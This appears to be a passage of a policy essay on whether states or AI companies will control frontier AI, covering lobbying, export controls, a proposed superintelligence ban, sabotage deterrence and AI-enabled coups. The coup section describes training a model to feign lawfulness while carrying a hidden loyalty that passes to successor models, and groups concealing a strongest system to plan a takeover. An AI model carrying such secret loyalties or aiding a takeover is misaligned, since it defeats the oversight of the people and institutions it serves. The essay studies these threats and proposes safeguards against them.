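The choice of growth rate matters much more. Fortune put the run rate at $47 billion in May. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) compares the third quarter with the second, while *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relays a social-media post that compares it with the same quarter of 2025. The table projects growth from October's $81 billion at each of these rates.

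| Growth that continues | Rate per month | Date of passing $5.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,127% a year | 23% | Mid-2028 |
| October's percentage growth | 14.1% | June 2029 |
| 45% a quarter | 13.2% | August 2029 |
| Average from May to October | 11.5% | January 2030 |
| $10 billion more every month | Falls over time | End of 2071 |

The second and last rows start from the same month of sales, but they are more than 40 years apart because the second repeats that month's percentage increase and the last repeats its dollar increase. Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). It would have to slow at some stage. On the June 2029 path, the company would be selling almost $27 trillion a year by June 2030, more than four-fifths of everything the US economy produces today. That could happen only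 if AI had transformed the whole economy, and then the government's tax revenue would be very different too.

### Why revenue is not sovereign power

Walmart sells more than $680 billion of goods a year, which is more than most governments collect in taxes, but it still has to pay when a county court orders it to. A government can spend most of its income as it likes and raise more by law, while a company has to spend most of its revenue on staying in business. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter despite its growth. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, eleven times its annual revenue run rate, and EconoTimes reports that nearly all of this is for computing capacity.

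Those commitments tie the company to places that officials can reach. A data centre stands in some county, draws power through a regulated utility's lines, and often belongs to a landlord such as Amazon or Google that has its own reasons to obey the law. Police could enter the building, or a court could order the utility to disconnect it. Courts can also freeze the company's bank accounts and summon its managers. Investors understand that the state has this power. Four days after the export directive of June 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down.

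A company that outgrew the government financially would still need a decisive strategic advantage to overrule it, because it could not turn its money into force. The state would notice anyone hiring a private army in California. Superhuman hacking or weapons design would be a lead in capability, which a poor company could have as easily as a rich one.

### A company that did have an army

The English East India Company is the hardest case for the claim that states eventually prevail over companies, because it had an army and tax revenue, which AI companies lack. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it became the dominant power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it commanded roughly 200,000 soldiers, more than many European states.

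The company also had supporters in Parliament, where many members owned its stock. In 1695 the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a leading minister, over a bribe from the company. In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, King George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the government fell.

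Parliament nevertheless took control in stages. It got its first real opportunity in 1772, when the company ran out of money and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 limited dividends, set up a governor-general and council in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on revenue and military affairs. In 1784 Fox's successor, William Pitt, created a Board of Control that could direct the company's civil and military government, although he left the directors most of their power over appointments. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, and in 1833 it ended the company's remaining commercial business. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

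The international relations scholars Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman explain this history in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). They call such bodies "company-states" because private investors owned them but a charter let them wage war, make treaties and run courts. European rulers relied on them when they lacked the money and administrators to project power across oceans. Company-states declined as governments became able to do this themselves, and as people came to think that war and government should belong only to states. Governments now leave frontier AI to companies for a similar reason, because they lack the staff and the computers. On this account, the companies' position would weaken if governments acquired both.

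The case is less reassuring about how quickly a state can regain control. Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first law regulating the East India Company, and another 85 to end its rule in India. During that time, a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal under the company's rule. Parliament could act slowly because the company never threatened Britain itself and letters to Calcutta took months anyway. A government that lost control of an AI developer for 16 years, or even 16 months, might not regain it.

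### Could a company move abroad?

A company that dislikes its government might try to move to another country. Manus tried this in China and failed. The best test of American reach comes from finance. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, left China in 2017, moved from one country to another and eventually said it had no headquarters. American prosecutors still reached it, because it wanted American customers and access to the dollar. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, later spent four months in prison.

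An AI developer would be much harder to move than an exchange. It would need to replace its data centres, and the best chips are American designs that cannot be exported to many countries without a US licence. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, depended on the US government's permission to export the chips. A developer that moved its headquarters might not escape American taxes, because the law treats a relocated company as American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it. It would also have to take its model weights abroad, which the Commerce Department could forbid by letter.

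The company could copy its weights abroad before anyone sent such a letter. This would make it harder for one government to stop the model everywhere, which matters if the aim is to prevent a dangerous system from running at all. But, as Herd observed, the company would still face an armed government, and a small country hosting the world's best AI would have strong reason to seize it.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. Earlier that year, an investment fund had bought a $2 billion stake in Binance using a digital currency issued by a company that Trump's family partly owns. The White House said that the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao unfairly. Whatever the reason for the pardon, it helped Zhao more than years of relocating had helped Binance.

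### What AI companies spend on politics

Capture means that officials keep their legal powers but use them as a company wishes. A company can seek this by lobbying, funding candidates, or exchanging staff with the government.

AI companies' lobbying is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times).

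These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $7.6 million an hour, so one hour's revenue would have paid for all three companies' lobbying. If lobbying worked well, they could easily spend a hundred times as much.

They have spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals before the November midterms. The money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day.

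Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

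### What the money won

The networks' largest battle was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

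After that, the industry mostly avoided contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost and that Democrats took control of Congress. Before the vote, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

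The AI networks' low win rate does not prove that their money was wasted. They copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, gives to candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026). Spending on favourites rewards loyal members of Congress, while spending on close races is meant to frighten the others. AI companies may have earned some gratitude in safe seats, but they have also shown that a candidate can oppose them and win.

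AI companies had not got the national rulebook either. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At the end of November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

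The companies have done better with the president, who disclaimed compulsory licensing in June and asked them to police themselves in September. It is hard to say how much their influence contributed, because he already favoured light regulation. But many of the people advising him came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy at the White House, and Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, came from the AI company Scale. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. Officials have also moved to the companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a few months after he stepped down as director of the NSA, and Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from President Biden's National Security Council.

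These moves give the government expertise that it badly needs, and former executives do not always protect the industry. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. An official might also favour one developer over its rivals, which would be capture by a single company.

Rivalry has so far been one of the main protections against capture, since the two networks' money largely cancelled out in the Bores race. If one company pulled far ahead, nobody might be able to match its spending. A company close to a decisive capability might need only to delay the government, which is much easier than choosing the next Congress. If officials have 18 months of warning and a licensing law takes 12, and lobbyists hold up the bill for seven months, the law would come a month too late. The 2026 election results are weak evidence of whether the industry could cause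 such a delay.

### When the government depends on the company

A government that relies on a company's systems can hurt itself by punishing the company. The US government already buys frontier AI from very few suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, a price clearly too low to be aimed at revenue. Once staff have built their work around a model, replacing it is slow and expensive. The Pentagon, for example, allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude.

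SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, shows how such dependence works in a dispute. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to decommission Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

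In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they write its rules and decide who may enter. He opened with the example of Facebook and Twitter, which suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In Bremmer's view, states now share power with these companies much as they share it with one another.

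The international relations scholar Stephen Walt replied in Foreign Policy that the companies would not remake the global order. States still have armies and police, citizens are loyal to their countries in a way that customers are not loyal to platforms, and governments can regulate or break up a company that becomes too powerful. China's campaign against Alibaba, which was under way at the time, supports his argument. By 2025, in *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer had become less worried about companies replacing the state and more worried about the two merging in the United States, where a few technology leaders had gained influence over the government.

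Some features of AI favour states and others favour companies. A supplier cannot switch off a model in the government's own data centre as it could a satellite service, but the government still needs somebody to supply newer versions. The government may also come to use AI to write its intelligence assessments and software and to test other AI systems. If officials depended on one company for all of this, they would be judging that company partly with its own tools.

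### Formal control in the service of other interests

Two works from 2025 describe a subtler way for state control to fail. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Citizens can vote and choose what to buy, but states also need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they have a reason to treat them reasonably well. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work, even if nobody plans this and no AI seeks power. Each firm replaces workers because its competitors do, and the growing AI companies use their wealth to push policy and public opinion towards replacing more of them.

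In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare economies where AI replaces workers with countries that depend on oil. A government funded by oil rather than workers' taxes has little need to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect as it replaces staff in large organisations from the bottom up. A firm would first stop hiring juniors, then lay off managers, and might eventually keep only its top executives or nobody at all. Powerful states and companies would then have no economic reason to care about ordinary people.

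A hypothetical example shows how this could limit a government that still had every legal power over AI developers. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. (Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century.) The state taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 15 from wages and 6 from capital. AI then doubles output to 200, but workers' share falls to 10%. The state now collects 5 from wages and 27 from capital. Its revenue has risen by about half, and 84% of it comes from capital.

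If a single AI company earns half of that capital income, it pays 13.5 of the state's 32 in revenue. Shutting it down for six months to deal with a dangerous model would cost the state about a fifth of a year's revenue. Officials could still order the shutdown, and a court might approve it, but finance ministers would argue against it. In late 2026, by contrast, the US Treasury would have lost very little tax from a pause at Anthropic, because the company was still running at a loss.

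These scenarios are not inevitable. Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its citizens, most likely because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so countries with strong institutions might cope with AI income too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while human power gradually erodes. That assumption may not hold, because frontier AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, and a society in serious decline might not be able to sustain them all.

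Voters also still have influence. Stan reports that on the night of the 2026 midterms they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, even though some of the world's richest companies wanted to build them. But nearly all of those voters' governments still got most of their money from taxes on people who work, shop and own homes, so we cannot infer from the votes what a government would do once most of its money came from data centres.

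## If states hold the power, what could they do with it?

A government that keeps both its legal power over AI developers and the will to use it can act decisively in ways that no company can. A company that wanted to stop its competitors would have to break into their computers or wreck their chips, and its staff could go to prison for it. A legislature can close those competitors' data centres by passing a law, and police can cut the power to any that ignore it. But a country's laws don't give its government any more right than a company has to disable a data centre in another country, and trying to do so might start a war. Foreign intelligence services also watch governments closely, so a state is less likely than a company to take its rivals by surprise.

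### Licensing, compute and prohibition at home

The mildest way for a government to decide who builds the most powerful AI is to require licences. Companies would still build AI, but officials would have to approve each large training run or new system. A state monopoly on compute is stricter, because companies couldn't train AI without access to the government's data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Sanders proposed in March 2026, is much weaker than a monopoly. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Companies would keep their existing data centres and could run automated AI researchers in them.

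The strictest option is prohibition. On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines prohibition with licensing. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI.

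The threshold is lower than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the threshold in

10^25 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A startup with 1,000 chips would need just under ten months. The pause would therefore stop practically all frontier training in the United States, and officials would have to keep track of some fairly small clusters as well.

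Violators of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and adds a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

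The bill also covers systems that a company never releases, which the government's 2026 measures mostly did not regulate. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A government with this power could step in before an intelligence explosion began, without waiting for the developer to release a product.

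Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. A precursor is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research, so by their own account the ban would cover AI that companies already use. This is a problem with the drafting, because a company can't obey a rule if it can't tell whether its existing models break it. But any ban on superintelligence will have this problem to some degree, because it would be too late to act after a superintelligence has done harm. The law therefore has to cover earlier, less dangerous systems.

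It is less clear whether the ban would bind the government itself. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include federal agencies, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Unless the final text rules this out, the Pentagon might argue that the ban does not apply to it. If that argument succeeded, the government would have a monopoly on building what the ban covers.

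Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control, and Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, should be a priority and might attract some Republicans. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

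Even if the full bill passed, it would determine who may build superintelligence only in the United States. Its sponsors recognise this, and according to their summary, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

### Controlling a rival's chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could rent remote access to the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026).

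The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 reach the limit. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a leading model. It can't easily avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because data centres that share resources over a network count as one.

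The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot is one company that could suffer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Suppose an American competitor releases a major model every six months and each release is an equal step forward. Over two years the competitor would take four steps, and Moonshot would take two instead of the four it would have taken without the rule. That is a substantial handicap, but Moonshot would still reach the same level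 later, and it could catch up sooner if Chinese chips improve or smugglers make up the shortfall. Chip controls lengthen a lead but don't determine who may build the most powerful AI. They may also make Beijing more afraid of what the United States will do with its lead.

### Withholding models from allies

A government can also use its companies' models as leverage over friendly countries. In June 2026 the American order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

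The threat is most serious where a country needs the models for its own defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that within 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65. If attacks are that cheap, defenders will want AI that finds the weaknesses first. A government that can withhold such AI could demand concessions, such as support for its chip controls or for a ban on certain training runs.

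Most allies couldn't easily build their own frontier models. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources regionally and keep open-weight models as a fallback, since outsiders can't switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers.

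That fallback was already fairly good in July 2026, when British and American government testers examined Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven of ten. Moonshot has since released a stronger model. An American government that withholds its models from allies risks pushing them towards Chinese ones, and it needs some of those allies for chips and chip-making machines. Withholding models seems more useful for winning concessions than for deciding who may build superintelligence.

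### Sabotage and mutual deterrence

Chip controls and withheld models would not stop a determined great power, but sabotage might. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the possibility of sabotage already limits what any state can do with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

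The theory starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals have reason to stop the project whether the state loses control of the system, which would put every other country in danger, or keeps control, which may let it dominate them. A state that understands this will expect sabotage and won't make the attempt. If the theory is right, the result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without a treaty.

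A rival state could begin with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to covertly degrade a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and its developers blame an ordinary bug. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. If covert methods failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre itself, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

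Four conditions have to hold for such threats to deter anyone:

- Rivals can see the project and tell roughly how far it has got.
- Both sides know which activities would provoke an attack.
- The project remains vulnerable until it is finished.
- The rival would really carry out the threat, despite the risk of retaliation.

The last three conditions depend heavily on timing. Let p be the chance that the project, if left alone, ends in domination or loss of control, let L be the rival's loss if that happens, let s be the chance that sabotage prevents it, and let C be the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The rival gains from sabotage only if

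s × p × L > C.

In this invented example, L is 100 and C is 10.

| Stage of the project | Danger if left alone (p) | Chance that sabotage works (s) | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4 | No |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 18 | Yes |
| Late | 60% | 10% | 6 | No |

Early on, an AI project doesn't look dangerous enough to justify an attack by a rival state. Late in the project, an attack may no longer work, because the developer may have copied the model to other sites or the model itself may help defend them. The rival has good reason to attack only in the middle stage. In a gradual takeoff, that stage might last a year or more, and the threat of attack could be convincing. If capability doubles every few weeks, the stage might end before intelligence agencies can report on it. Deterrence therefore depends on slow, visible progress, much as government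 control at home does.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Critics doubt all four conditions. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may misread each other's progress. A government that watches data centres could miss an advance that comes from better methods, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact red line. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it is creating dangerous models. Inspections would help a lot, but states would have to agree to them.

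Fully automated AI research would be a natural red line, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it could give one state complete dominance. But companies approach it by degrees. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before didn't tell a foreign government whether the line was one year away or five. If China's leaders were already prepared to stop any American bid for superintelligence, that report should have worried them a great deal. Their known responses to American progress in 2026 were export rules and travel restrictions. Either they didn't consider the danger great enough, or deterrence is not yet the default that the theory describes. (Successful covert sabotage would leave little public evidence, so this test is weak.)

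Deterrence also conflicts with security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Better protection against theft is one of the main reasons to involve the government in frontier AI, but if that protection worked well, it would also shut out the hackers and insiders that the gentler forms of sabotage depend on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can resist cyberattacks and similar sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

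The defenders answer that no project can protect itself fully. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

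The hardest problem is perhaps making the threat credible. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Covert sabotage is therefore a more believable option, but it is harder to use as a threat because it works best when the victim never finds out.

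*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the main dangers of four possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

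The ratings are the judgement of one team that strongly favours a halt, but they capture an important difference between the two most coercive futures. Both carry a high risk of war, but the threat of sabotage at least slows AI development, whereas a national project pushes it forward quickly and, if it succeeds, leaves one government with nobody to restrain it.

### Who inside the state would decide?

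"The state" is also a simplification, because particular people would give the orders. In the United States, who gives them already varies from case to case. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule under its own legal powers, but the department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress would make the basic decision and a new department would grant the charters. The president would probably give an order to sabotage a foreign project in secret, and most of Congress might learn of it from news reports.

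This matters much more if AI lets a small group act alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders, or at least stay in their barracks, and officials have to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 10,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, it has a 0.999^10,000 chance of staying secret, or about 1 in 22,000. If AI systems do the work and only ten people have to know, the chance is 99%.

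A head of state could exploit this power fairly openly. He could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, and justify each step as efficiency or national security. The systems could then monitor opponents, help him evade the courts or, in the extreme case, carry out a coup by force. He could order the systems from any contractor that accepted his terms, without building them himself.

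The leaders of an AI company have no army, so their most likely way to seize power is to use the government's. They could train a model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving them, then sell it to the armed forces. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass on the secret loyalty. The conspirators might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. Alternatively, a group within a company or a government project could keep the strongest system to itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons. Automated research makes this easier because the group needs fewer employees, and fewer people see what the system can do.

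Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against both kinds of plotter. They say developers should train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let outside auditors check for secret loyalties, and log how even their most senior staff use the strongest systems. They want governments to require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular person, and to buy it from several developers so that a single hidden loyalty can't spread through all the armed forces. They also want more than one institution to have access to the best models, because a legislature that depends on the president's AI can hardly use it to supervise him.

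Some of these safeguards are in tension with the Pentagon's 2026 demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. The two are compatible in principle, because a model that refuses an illegal order is not refusing a lawful use. In practice, somebody has to decide during the crisis whether an order is lawful. If the model always accepts the president's judgement, it offers no protection against a president planning a coup, but if it may overrule him, the military has to trust whoever trained it. Several independent developers and auditors reduce this problem, but a state monopoly on AI would remove most of them.

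### How much of the danger remains when a state acts?

Critch objected to a company's pivotal act partly because the plan would frighten competitors into racing and would require staff who are comfortable with sabotage. A government that acts within its own borders largely avoids both problems. A ban covers every domestic developer at once, so none has to fear that another will use the pause to get ahead, and inspectors would be enforcing a published law rather than committing sabotage. The government also escapes Yudkowsky's dilemma, that any AI strong enough to stop all other projects is itself dangerous, because it doesn't need AI to stop domestic projects. The US government, for example, can close an American data centre with a court order and some police officers.

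None of this helps against a foreign rival. China has no more reason to trust an American government that plans to disable its data centres than a company has to trust a competitor with the same plan, and unlike a company, China can respond with military force. Mistakes would also be more dangerous. Acting on weak evidence about a Chinese project could start a war, whereas Anthropic lost 18 days of sales when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models in June on evidence that may have been weak.

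A state that wanted to stop a nuclear-armed rival without a war might try to use overwhelmingly powerful AI. It would face Yudkowsky's dilemma in full, because it would have to build the kind of system it wants to keep everyone else from having. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they believed the alternative was defeat. The Manhattan Project's Arthur Compton set a much stricter limit of three in a million on the risk that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

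Concentrated power is more dangerous in the hands of a state than a company. If a company misused its AI, a government would still have the authority to intervene. A government is checked only by its own courts, legislature and voters, and a leader with AI soldiers and officials might be able to ignore all of them. Those checks would mostly stay in place if the state acted through a law with published terms and left several developers independent. A secret national project would weaken them, even if the state never used it to attack anyone.

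## When would states bargain rather than coerce?

A government that attacks a rival's AI project risks retaliation, and the rival risks losing the project. Both would do better with an agreement that gave each about what it could expect to win by force, without the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) presents the standard model of why states sometimes fight even though a deal would leave both better off. The model applies to any dispute that two states could settle by force, including one over who may build the most powerful AI.

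### Why a deal usually exists

Suppose that states A and B dispute a stake worth 100, and that A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it. The winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both of them better off than a war would. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are a and b, as fractions of the stake, A's share can lie anywhere between

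p − a and p + b.

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. A's strength shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B, which would expect to get nothing from fighting, could still gain from a deal.

In a dispute over AI, the stake might include income from AI, a say in which systems anyone may train, and safety from attack. If a war between nuclear powers cost each side 40, the range would run from 20 to 100, and the two governments would have many possible deals.

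### Why talks can still fail

Leaders know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they have reason to exaggerate their strength. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning and B believes its own chance is 50%, A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 40. That adds up to 110, more than there is to divide, so they can't agree.

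Honest talks might correct the mistake, but they often require leaders to give up a military advantage. Before the war of 1904–5, many Russians thought Japan's army was weak. According to Fearon, Japan couldn't convince them otherwise by announcing its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a powerful secret AI has the same problem. It could prove that its model can break into a rival's military network by showing how, but the rival would then fix the weakness.

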